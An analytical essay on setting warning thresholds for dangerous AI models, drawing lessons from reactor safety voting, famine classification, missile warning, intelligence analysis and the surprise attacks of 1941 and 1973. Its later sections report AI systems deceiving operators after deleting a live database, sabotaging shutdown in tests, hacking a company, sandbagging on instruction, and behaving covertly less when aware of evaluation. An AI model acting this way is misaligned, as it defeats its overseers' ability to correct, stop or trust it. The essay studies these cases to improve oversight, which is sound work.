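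The reviewers declined to give numbers for their main findings because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. They said the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". Their caution is reasonable, but a developer still has to compare the result with a threshold. If weak confirmation halves the odds of danger (an illustrative figure, not the reviewers'), a 10 percent probability falls to 5.3 percent, still above the 4.8 percent threshold. Weak evidence of absence can justify ruling out the danger only if it was already unlikely or missing it would not do much harm.

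Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they had little contact with DeepMind. Their approach counters a developer's bias but could introduce the opposite bias. But DeepMind had acknowledged some of the same weaknesses, including that its tests might be too hard or too specific and that a model might underperform on purpose.

### Reactors act on two of four sensors

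Nuclear reactors use the best-known k-of-n rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes a design in which four separate channels measure the pressure in part of the cooling system. If two of the four readings exceed the limit, the system cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core and stop the reaction. A single failed channel can therefore neither shut down the reactor by itself nor prevent a shutdown.

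With tests like those in the worked example, a two-of-four rule would catch 97.3 percent of dangerous models and falsely flag 5.2 percent of harmless ones. It would miss far fewer dangerous models than two-of-three, at less than half the total cost, excluding the cost of the fourth test. Adding an independent test can therefore be more useful than debating at length how to count the existing three.

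The reactor rule also covers missing evidence. If a channel loses power, the system counts the loss as a vote to shut down. Technicians can put a channel into the same state while they test it, so that a vote from any one of the other three is enough to trigger a shutdown. Anthropic did the reverse in its February survey when it counted a missing answer as a no.

Reactor engineers still have to limit false alarms. According to a report by Idaho National Laboratory, trips of the protection system were the second most common cause of reactor shutdowns, after problems with the feedwater supply. The report also discusses how to reduce spurious trips.

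Counting votes makes sense in a reactor because the four channels measure the same quantity equally well, and technicians can check each one with an artificial signal. The channels also have separate wiring, equipment racks and power supplies, so most faults affect only one of them. Software weakens that separation. Draft guidance from the NRC (2020) warns that a hidden defect in digital equipment can make several channels fail together, or set off a safety system when nothing is wrong. AI tests meet the reactor's conditions even less well, since they measure different things with unknown accuracy and often share a setup. A developer that copied the two-of-four rule without the separation would get much less protection than a calculation that assumes independent failures would suggest.

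### Famine classification allows for a missing measurement

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC (2024), is the standard international agencies use to identify famine, and it has three thresholds. At least 20 percent of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease.

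The rule for classifying a famine is stricter than the "two out of three" people often describe. Analysts can classify a famine "with solid evidence" if there is clear evidence that an area has crossed all three thresholds. They can classify it "with reasonable evidence" if there is clear evidence for two and they judge from the wider evidence that the area has probably crossed the third. They can therefore classify a famine when a measurement is missing, but not when reliable data show that deaths are below the threshold.

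This flexibility matters because war and flooding often keep investigators out of the worst-affected places. Requiring a full set of measurements would make famine hardest to identify where it is most likely. AI developers face a similar problem when a decisive laboratory trial would take too long. They could allow the same flexibility by accepting strong results on two kinds of test when the third is missing, provided they explain in writing why the third would probably also be positive.

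The IPC also sends difficult cases, including those on which the analysts can't agree, to a committee of independent experts. Even so, the thresholds are a poor model for an early warning. The IPC acknowledges that many people will have died by the time anyone declares a famine, so it issues separate warnings when an area has a realistic chance of famine.

### Missile warning looks for a second type of sensor

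The United States designed its missile warning system around two different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and several minutes later ground radars should detect the missile itself. In their Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this arrangement a critical cross-check for ambiguous data. The two sensors should rarely make the same mistake, because something a satellite mistakes for a hot engine is unlikely to also look like a missile to a radar.

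On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had accidentally put simulated attack data into the live warning computer. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers checked the raw satellite and radar data within minutes, found no sign of an attack, and cancelled the alert. The three screens agreed because they showed the same false data, so counting them as three separate warnings would have been a dangerous mistake.

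On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported five launches from American missile fields. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) concludes that the system had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engines. Because all five reports came from one system, they were closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. In likelihood-ratio terms, five launches were an improbable observation even if war had begun. Petrov also distrusted the new satellites, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite with a different viewing angle, so that sunlight could not blind both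 satellites at once.

American officers used something close to an any-of rule for investigating warnings, with no agreement required, but they demanded much more before responding. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level of conference, and none ever led to the highest, which would have included the president. AI developers could also investigate any single warning and require much more before responding, since a false alarm that leads only to more testing does relatively little harm.

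The required standard of evidence also depends on what the warning is for. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes American military rules from 2011. Commanders in a regional conflict accept more false alarms in return for faster warnings, because short-range missiles arrive quickly and troops need time to react. Warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States must be unambiguous, even though they use some of the same satellites. The difference fits the formula F ÷ (F + M), because a false alarm might send troops into shelters in the first case and start a nuclear war in the second.

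A second set of written biology questions adds little independent evidence to the first, because leaked answers or a talent for written tests could raise a model's score on both. A trial in which people do laboratory work is a more independent check, since neither would help a model much there. But one such trial took more than a year, so a developer that required both types of evidence would often have to decide about a new model before the second type arrived.

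## How do intelligence analysts weigh conflicting indicators?

Intelligence analysts have to judge whether a government means to start a war next month from troop movements, speeches and rumours, usually without knowing how often each kind of sign misleads. No instrument can check their judgment the way radar can check a satellite's report of a missile launch within minutes. Their method, called indications and warning, developed in the United States after the Second World War. One of the few detailed accounts by a practitioner is *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), which condenses a classified textbook of the early 1970s. Cynthia Grabo was a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and spent 25 of those years working for the Watch Committee, an interagency group that looked for signs of coming attacks.

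### From a list of acts to a warning

Before a crisis, analysts list what a country would have to do before attacking, such as supplying its troops, moving them and preparing its public. Each of these acts is an indicator, and evidence that one is happening is an indication. For example, mobilisation is an indicator, and a report that reservists in one district have been called up is an indication. Analysts build the list from what any army needs to fight, what they know of this army's doctrine, and what the country did in its last real crisis. Grabo thought that writing the list might be more useful than having it, because it makes specialists work through the adversary's preparations in detail.

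As reports arrive, the analyst enters them in a chronology under the date each event happened, which may be weeks before anyone reported it. The analyst also includes rumours and oddities, with a note on how reliable they are. The dates matter because a government decision tends to set off several actions at once. If a change in propaganda began in the same week as a secret call-up of reservists, both may come from the same decision, even if the reports arrived a month apart.

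The analyst then has to decide what the entries mean together. For the most striking ones, Grabo's crucial question is "how rare is it?" A troop movement could be an exercise, but governments hardly ever mobilise the whole country, form wartime commands or release nuclear weapons to field commanders unless they are preparing for war. A few acts like these therefore outweigh a long list of ordinary ones. The rare acts have high likelihood ratios because they would be very improbable if no attack were coming.

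Even then, leaders can call off an attack at the last minute. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security. This is compatible with Grabo's view that some indicators are unambiguous, because a country may clearly be preparing for war while it is still uncertain whether it will attack. A policymaker who waits for certainty about the attack will probably wait too long.

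The last step is to make the policymaker understand the warning. Grabo held that a warning doesn't exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that it is a warning. The National Intelligence University (2024) similarly describes warning as explicit communication meant to prompt a response. Wording can affect what the policymaker understands. For example, a report that new units increase an enemy's ability to attack "if he should decide to do so" suggests that the enemy hasn't decided yet, although governments rarely move large forces without a plan.

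Even a clear warning may not lead to action. On 15 November 1950, a US interagency committee gave what Grabo considered substantial warning that China would intervene in the Korean War on a large scale. American and allied forces kept advancing without preparing defences, and the main Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Engelsberg Ideas' *Knowing Russia was going to invade Ukraine was not enough* distinguishes failures to interpret information from failures to respond to the interpretation. In Korea, the failure to respond was the bigger problem by November 1950.

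### Why not count the indicators, or wait for agreement?

According to Grabo, ticking items off a list has never produced a warning and never will. Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the acts on a comprehensive list, and intelligence services detect only some of those. A country could therefore be about to attack while most items on the list remain unticked. Every crisis also involves acts that nobody thought to list.

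The number of new indications can fall as an attack approaches. Grabo's CIA article *Strategic Warning* explains that the most visible preparations, such as large deployments and the movement of supplies, often begin weeks or months ahead. Once they are complete, there may be few new signs to observe. An analyst who counts only the latest reports could conclude that the danger is fading when the army is ready to attack.

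Analysts who wait for proof can recognise a threat months late. When the first two North Vietnamese regiments arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, the American analysts who tracked enemy units took ten months to accept that they were there. Once they had accepted that North Vietnam was sending whole regiments, they rarely needed more than two months to recognise another from similar evidence. Grabo therefore blames the first delay on the novelty of the evidence.

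She was just as wary of consensus. In her experience, the most accurate judgement in a crisis often came from a minority within each agency, while the majority in every agency was wrong. A formal dissent by one agency would not reveal this internal disagreement. Involving more people also tended to weaken the judgement until everyone could accept it.

This is a good reason to make sure that decision-makers hear the minority, but it is only weak evidence that the minority is right. Grabo draws on experience and examples, mostly from crises that ended in an attack, and does not count how often a worried minority turned out to be wrong. Without that count, nobody can say how much a minority's alarm should raise the estimated risk.

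### An empty entry is not a reassuring one

Evidence that an adversary has not taken an essential step can be the most important evidence. If an army releases its experienced soldiers, it is probably not about to attack. But many signs that look reassuring only reflect missing information. Grabo therefore distinguishes a lack of information from true negative indications, where analysts could have seen the step and can establish that it wasn't taken.

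A field officer who reports "troop movements, negative" should say which roads and barracks were checked. Analysts should avoid writing "we have no evidence that" something is happening if they had little chance of finding any. They can instead list the preparations that might be happening undetected. AI developers could report their findings in the same way. "No evidence of sabotage" means much more if a developer has searched the records of all its AI agents than if it has searched a sample, and readers need to know which it did.

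### Czechoslovakia, 1968

On the night of 20 August 1968, the Soviet Union and several allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop a programme of liberal reforms. American intelligence had plenty of reliable information about the build-up. Some of the Soviet units that later invaded had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May. One regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May and then had to return it. In June, Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, officially for a joint exercise.

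Analysts used to sort indicators by how soon before an attack they expected to see them. Mobilised units at a border would normally be a late sign, but these units waited more than three months. Anyone who predicted an invasion within days would have seemed wrong by June. That experience helps explain why Grabo considered fixed timetables misleading and wanted analysts to keep considering old indications.

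To judge what such a build-up means, Grabo proposes five questions:

- Is the leadership committed to the objective?
- Could military force achieve it, at least in part?
- Are the necessary forces in place or on their way?
- Have the other options run out?
- Is the risk tolerable?

Firm yes answers to all five questions make military action likely, and a single no makes it less likely. For Czechoslovakia, Grabo answers yes to all five. The Soviet leadership was preoccupied with the country all summer, several rounds of political pressure had failed, and invading carried little military risk. Her answer about other options is the most debatable, and she concedes that some might say the Soviet Union had not exhausted them. She was also answering after the invasion, when it was much easier to see that the options had run out.

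Many analysts nevertheless expected no invasion. They believed that the Soviet Union valued better relations with the United States more than its control of Eastern Europe. Grabo thinks they had not really tried to see the matter as Soviet leaders did. Some important reports also never reached senior officials, partly because there was too much material to pass on, but more, she thinks, because of errors of judgement.

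The five questions can also fail when an adversary makes a mistake, because they assume it will act sensibly. Analysts using them would not have predicted that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba in 1962, because the risk was far too high. Grabo attributes that decision to a gross miscalculation of how the United States would react.

### Heuer's matrix

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), former CIA officer Richards Heuer described a more explicit procedure for weighing evidence, called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then considers how well each item of evidence fits each explanation. An item that fits all of them equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however alarming it looks. Heuer compares it to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide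 which illness it is.

The table applies the idea to 1968. The ratings are illustrative.

| Evidence | Invasion | Pressure without invasion | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet units moved to the border in May | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Soviet troops entered the country in June | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Units at the border stayed ready for over three months | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Repeated political pressure failed | Fits | Fits less well | No bearing |
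| Forces then moved in a hurry | Fits | Fits less well | Fits poorly |

The first two rows were the most conspicuous evidence, but they don't help to distinguish between an exercise, a bluff and an invasion. The third counts against an exercise. Only the last two help to separate an invasion from a bluff, and they do so weakly, because a convincing bluff requires many of the same preparations. An analyst could therefore have been sure that this was not an exercise and still have been unsure whether an invasion would follow.

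Heuer advises analysts to try to reject hypotheses, and to prefer the one with the least evidence against it over the one with the most evidence for it. They then check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items that might be wrong or deceptive, and list future events that would change their minds. Heuer warned against taking the conclusion straight from the matrix. If an analyst simply adds up the inconsistencies, a weak one can count as much as a decisive one.

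### What happened when researchers tested the method

Tests of structured methods for comparing hypotheses have had mixed results. In an experiment by Robert Folker (2000), cited in Grabo's book, analysts worked through two real past international crises, and those familiar with such methods had an advantage. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that Heuer's method reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis.

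Later tests with working analysts were less encouraging. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who used the method were better at recognising which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method.

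These experiments gave participants the hypotheses and used tasks with a known correct answer, so they are good evidence that filling in a matrix doesn't make people better at combining probabilities. They are weaker evidence about whether such methods stop a group from ignoring an unpopular hypothesis altogether, which is the benefit Grabo hoped for.

Simple arithmetic worked better. The 2018 study adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and averaged them across the group, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Averaging separate estimates is different from writing a text that everyone agrees to sign, so this result doesn't contradict Grabo's distrust of consensus. Suppose nine analysts put the chance of an attack at 1 percent and the tenth puts it at 60 percent. A majority would vote to dismiss the danger, but the average estimate is 6.9 percent, which is enough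 to justify acting if a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

### A warning scale for loss of control over AI

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applied indications and warning to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave as intended.
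- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or other outside resources beyond set limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training.
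- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

Evidence of these behaviours feeds into a scale with six levels.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across real uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
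| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but one of their examples shows how hard the scale is to apply. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data. The report classes this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. Those three indicators, together with the concealment and measurable harm, point to level 4.

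Yet the report also describes the event as isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like level 2. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The false claim about the database delayed its recovery but did not make it impossible, so by that test the case falls below level 4. The scale doesn't specify which criterion takes priority, or whether three indicators are enough without the other signs.

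The count of three indicators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the indicators overlap and the same fact can be counted more than once. The report defines deception to include leaving out key information, self-preserving behaviour to include concealing errors, and scheming to include planning to evade oversight. An assistant that hides one mistake could meet all three definitions.

The lower levels depend on where a behaviour appears, which can also mislead. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was not in public use, but it attacked a real company. Someone who looked only at the model's status could call this a research finding and place it at level 1.

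Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. But they don't assign probabilities to the scale's levels, and they leave detailed countermeasures to later publications. The scale could help officials ask better questions, but it currently provides only the condition in an if-then commitment, and states it imprecisely.

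### A model is not a state preparing for war

Some intelligence practice carries over well to AI evaluation. Grabo told analysts to assume that an adversary was hiding something and that they were seeing only part of its preparations. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated, so a clean test result may partly reflect that awareness.

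But the method works in large part because preparing for war is expensive and disruptive. Governments rarely call up half a million reservists just for show, so Grabo trusted such acts more than threats, which are easy to make. False statements are also easy for an AI model to make, and models make them for many reasons, including error. Evaluators need to know how often ordinary, harmless models produce the same behaviour before they can treat it as a warning.

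A state also has leaders whose decisions connect its actions, whereas the report's examples come from different companies' models, some of them years apart. If one model lies to its operator, another resists shutdown and a third writes insecure code, these events aren't evidence of a common plan. They may show that current training methods often produce unwanted behaviour, which is a real concern but a different one from a single system moving towards a loss of control. The chronology would be more useful for one developer's models, where investigators could check whether several oddities began after the same change in training.

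The scale also measures little of a model's capability, since most of the seven indicators describe how it behaves rather than what it could do. Grabo considered an accurate account of capabilities more important than anything else, and dismissed years of violent propaganda from countries that lacked the means to act on it. On this scale, a weak model that lies often could rank above a very capable one that has not been caught. Capability enters mainly at the higher levels, as more sophisticated behaviour or the capacity to operate autonomously. A developer would need to read the indicators alongside separate tests of the abilities that loss of control requires.

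AI evaluators have a large advantage over intelligence analysts because they can repeat a test and change its conditions. Nobody could rerun the summer of 1968 with a different Czech government to see what the Soviet army would do. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the same shutdown test on OpenAI's o3 100 times, and the model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of them. When the researchers gave clearer instructions that shutdown took priority, sabotage became less common, but some models still did it. Unclear instructions therefore explain part of the behaviour but not all of it, which observation alone could not have established.

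The record of past cases is the hardest gap to fill. Analysts revised their indicator lists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia because they could compare the lists with what the Soviet army had done. Even with such a record, a method is hard to score because, as Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary*, there are many outcomes between full success and complete failure of a warning. Analysts can learn even less from a crisis that ends peacefully because, as Grabo notes, some doubt always remains about which acts were real preparations for war. Every AI incident so far has this problem, because none has ended in a lasting loss of control. Nobody knows which of the seven behaviours would come first, or whether three of them together are a worse sign than one.

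Researchers can partly make up for this by deliberately creating the behavior they want to detect. They have trained models to behave deceptively and found that the deception survived safety training. OpenAI did something similar when it told GPT-6 Astra to secretly underperform. Such experiments measure how often a warning system misses a known case, which the analysts of 1968 could not do. The experiments can't show whether deception that arises unprompted would look the same.

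## Why did the warnings before Pearl Harbor not produce readiness?

The American commanders in Hawaii received a war warning ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and both acted on it. Lieutenant General Walter Short, whose troops were there to protect the fleet, put them on alert against sabotage. Admiral Husband Kimmel ordered his Pacific Fleet to attack suspected submarines. On the morning of 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft from undetected carriers killed 2,403 Americans and sank or damaged eight battleships, while Japan lost 29 aircraft. In *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short*, a Defense Department review, Dorn (1995) concluded that the United States probably couldn't have prevented the attack but could have greatly reduced the losses with better preparation.

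### Who knew what

American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941. Very few people could see the decoded messages, known as Magic, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned they were broken. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), the Central Intelligence Group's study of the congressional investigation, reports that the general who ran the Army's intelligence branch had no access to Magic, although one of his subordinates delivered it to other officials. It also reports that two senior admirals in Washington thought Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, was receiving Magic, and that neither of them checked in more than six months.

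The table draws mainly on Dorn's reconstruction of who had each piece of evidence before the attack.

| Evidence | Who had it | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's request for exact ship positions in Pearl Harbor, translated 9 October | Washington | Unusual interest in the harbour |
| War warnings, 27 November | Washington, Kimmel, Short | War within days, probably in the Far East |
| Early change of Japanese naval call signs, 1 December | Washington, Kimmel | Naval preparations, place unknown |
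| No radio traffic from four carriers, 2 December | Washington, Kimmel | Carriers in home waters, or at sea and silent |
| Japanese orders to destroy codes, 3–6 December | Washington, Kimmel and, according to his staff, Short | War very soon, place unknown |
| Tokyo's order to deliver its final note at 1 p.m. Washington time, 7 December | Washington | Something would happen at about 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii, place unknown |

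Only the request for ship positions pointed clearly to Pearl Harbor. The congressional committee thought the commanders should have received it, but accepted that nobody could have concluded from it that Japan planned to bomb the ships. Japan was also gathering information on naval bases in Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila, so some interest in Pearl Harbor would be expected even without a planned attack. Dorn adds that the request might have strengthened the suspicion of sabotage and so made Short more confident in the wrong precaution.

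The burning of codes was better evidence of when war would come. Nearly all the witnesses considered it the most significant sign, between 27 November and 6 December, that war was imminent. Kimmel didn't think it vital and never told Short, who later testified that the news would have affected him more than anything else. Kimmel also treated missing information as reassuring when he assumed that the silent carriers were in home waters.

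### The alert against sabotage

Short had three levels of alert. The first covered sabotage and unrest on the islands, the second added defence against attack by aircraft, ships and submarines, and the third prepared for an all-out assault. The warning he received on 27 November went out in the name of General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, but several people had drafted it. It said that talks with Japan had all but ended and that hostile action was possible at any moment, but it didn't mention an alert level. It ordered Short to carry out reconnaissance and any other measures he thought necessary, but without alarming civilians, and to report what he had done.

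Within an hour, Short chose the first level and replied: "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." According to the *Critical Period* chapter of the Army Pearl Harbor Board's 1944 report, the secretary of war and the head of war planning initialled this reply, and it bore a rubber stamp from Marshall's office. Marshall could not remember seeing it. It was filed behind a reply from the Philippines that he had initialled, so he may have looked only at the top sheet. The board found no record that anyone questioned Short's choice, although the commanders in the Philippines, in Panama and on the West Coast had all reported stronger measures in response to similar orders.

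Short testified that when the War Department didn't comment on his report, he was "a hundred percent convinced that they agreed with it". The board held that the department shared the responsibility because it had asked for the report and then not corrected it. On 28 November the department also sent Short an order about subversive activities, and he answered with a long account of his precautions against sabotage. That exchange may have reassured him, but it can't explain his choice, because he had made it the day before.

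In January 1941, the secretary of the navy had listed the threats to Pearl Harbor in order of importance and probability: bombing from the air, torpedoes from the air, and sabotage. In March, the senior Army and Navy air officers in Hawaii had warned that a fast raiding force might arrive without warning from intelligence. But a higher alert would have interrupted training and the ferrying of aircraft to the Philippines, and Short believed that Washington expected nothing worse than sabotage. The first alert level, against sabotage, caused little disruption, was unlikely to alarm anyone, and let him report that he had acted.

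It also left the Army more exposed to an air attack. Because Short feared sabotage more than bombs, his aircraft were parked wing to wing and the protective shelters built for them stayed empty. The fighters were on four hours' notice, and the ammunition for the mobile anti-aircraft guns was stored elsewhere. The Army couldn't bring its anti-aircraft batteries into action during the first wave.

Kimmel's warning was just as open to interpretation. It ordered a "defensive deployment". The admiral who drafted it meant that the fleet should leave the harbour, but Kimmel kept the ships in port with their bows towards the exit, and nobody in the Navy Department objected. Short also wrongly assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel wrongly assumed that the Army would put its radar, guns and fighters on alert. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that surprise includes the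 contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

The warning of 27 November was correct, the commanders believed it, and protective measures came into force the same day. But the commanders had to work out for themselves which measures they needed, and Short picked one that protected his aircraft against the wrong threat. An order to go to the second level of his alert plan would have made that mistake much less likely. Washington could have given that order, because Marshall had read a version of the plan and written to Short about it in October.

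### The last hour

More specific warnings came on the morning of the attack. Between 6:33 and 6:45, the Navy sank a small submarine near the harbour entrance. The report reached the local naval chief of staff at 7:12, but nobody passed it to Short. The admiral responsible later said that he had been thinking only of a submarine attack.

At 7:02, two privates at an Army radar station picked up a large formation of aircraft 132 miles away. The station was due to close at seven, but they had left the set on so that one of them could practise. They telephoned the information centre, where the only officer on duty was a lieutenant there for training. He was expecting a flight of American bombers and told the privates, in effect, to forget it. The Army board called this indefensible. Dorn thought it reasonable to assume the aircraft were friendly, since the equipment was new and the operators inexperienced.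 Dorn is fairer to the lieutenant, but the board was right that he should have looked for someone competent to decide.

Marshall sent a final warning that morning, after he learned of the one o'clock deadline. The Army's radio couldn't get through to Hawaii, so the message centre used a commercial telegraph company, and nobody tried the Navy's radio or the telephone. Short's headquarters did not have the decoded text until 2:58 p.m., seven hours after the first bombs fell.

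Even a perfect response to the radar contact would have come too late to get most of the fighters into the air. The attack began at 7:55. Short's choice of alert had left those fighters on four hours' notice, so they needed a warning by 3:55, about three hours before the radar detected anything. He testified that the crews would have had time to spread the aircraft out but not to launch them. The ships' guns were firing within about five minutes of the start of the attack because Kimmel had kept them ready.

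### Were there enough signals?

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND, gave the best-known explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere. Several agencies held parts of the evidence, but secrecy and bureaucracy kept anyone from combining them. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines among the other possible targets. The request for ship positions is easy to pick out once the target is known, but in October 1941 it was one of many intercepted messages about spying.

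Some of the noise that obscured the threat to Hawaii was accurate. The warnings of 27 November pointed to the Philippines and South-East Asia, and Japan did attack there on the same day as Hawaii. The mistake was to treat good evidence of one attack as a reason not to expect another. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Schelling blamed "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". In *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article for the CIA's journal, Northridge adds national stereotypes and wishful thinking among intelligence officers as causes.

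David Kahn, in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991), and Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), argued instead that the United States lacked usable signals of the attack, so the failure lay more in collecting intelligence than in analysing it. The record supports them on the lack of signals about where Japan would attack. The Japanese force crossed the Pacific in radio silence, and the US Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer testified that the Navy had received no word of it from any source.

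The commanders could have prepared for an air attack without being able to predict one. The congressional committee found that they had enough information to justify a higher state of readiness, which is compatible with Kahn's and Levite's view. Short knew that war was close, that Japan tended to attack without declaring war, and that his own air commander considered a surprise raid possible. Even a small chance of a disastrous raid is a good reason to keep ammunition beside the guns.

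Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, gives a third explanation. He compares failures with successes and finds that preventing surprise takes precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it, rather than more imagination or better analysis. According to E-International Relations' *On the Role of Intelligence in the Pacific Theater*, Dahl classes most of the warnings before Pearl Harbor as general and strategic, with only a few specific ones about Hawaii.

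Dahl's contrasting case is the Battle of Midway, six months later. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) describes how Navy codebreakers in Hawaii, who could read only a small part of Japan's naval messages, worked out that Japan was planning an operation against a place it called "AF". They believed AF was Midway. To check, the Americans had the base there broadcast a false report that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, trusted the codebreakers and had carriers waiting, which sank four of the carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor.

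Midway fits Dahl's explanation, but it fits Kahn's and Levite's nearly as well, because the intelligence was so much better than before Pearl Harbor. The commander had changed too, and the journal article *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) attributes much of the difference to individuals. After December 1941, American admirals were also much easier to persuade that Japan might attack. The two cases differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much each difference mattered. The submarine and the radar contact are better evidence that receptive leaders matter, since both warnings were specific and neither led anyone to raise the alert.

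### Which lessons apply to AI triggers?

Short would have been free to choose the sabotage alert whichever scholar is right about the signals, so the case for naming in advance both the measure and the danger it should stop holds either way. A finding that a model "may be dangerous" also leaves a developer free to choose its response. For example, filters on a public chatbot would not have stopped the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. But a developer that responded to a warning about its internal models by improving those filters could truthfully report that it had acted.

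Washington's silence has a parallel in AI oversight. A board or regulator that receives a developer's account of its safeguards should check whether they match the danger and tell the developer what it finds, because the developer may otherwise take an acknowledgement as approval. It should also check whether the tests can give enough notice to build each safeguard. If a developer starts work on securing its model weights only after a laboratory trial comes back positive, the protection may not be ready until years later.

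The value of better analysis depends on whether Wohlstetter is right. If a developer already has the decisive evidence, scattered among teams and buried under other results, it should pool its results and test them against rival explanations. If Kahn and Levite are right, that work would reveal little, and the money should go to new tests. Developers probably face both problems. Re-examining the notebooks from the 2025 laboratory trial helped explain why so many novices failed, but no reanalysis could make up for the small number of successes.

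Dahl's finding would make a poor rule for triggers. Leaders may well respond best to specific warnings, but the most specific ones at Pearl Harbor came in the last hour and a half, and an if-then commitment is supposed to make a developer act sooner than that. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the choice between raising an alarm and waiting to learn more, and in its model the answer depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving. When there is time, a developer can design a test to settle a particular doubt, as the codebreakers did and as OpenAI did when it rebuilt a hacking test whose flaws GPT-6 Astra might have memorized.

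## Why did Israel discount the warnings of October 1973?

On 6 October 1973, Egypt attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal while Syria attacked them on the Golan Heights, both on land Israel had captured in 1967. The war lasted 19 days and killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers. Unlike American officers in 1941, who had not known where Japan would strike, Israeli officers could see both armies massing opposite them, and several well-placed people had warned of war. Yet the day before the attack, the head of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, told the General Staff that the chance of imminent war was "lower than low", according to Gross (2020), in *Declassified*.

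Israel's defence depended on reservists, who needed time to reach their units. Leaders expected at least 48 hours' warning. They got about ten.

### The conception

The low estimate rested on an assumption that Israelis later called "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the failure, this assumption held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. In practice, analysts were waiting for Egypt to acquire advanced strike aircraft or long-range missiles.

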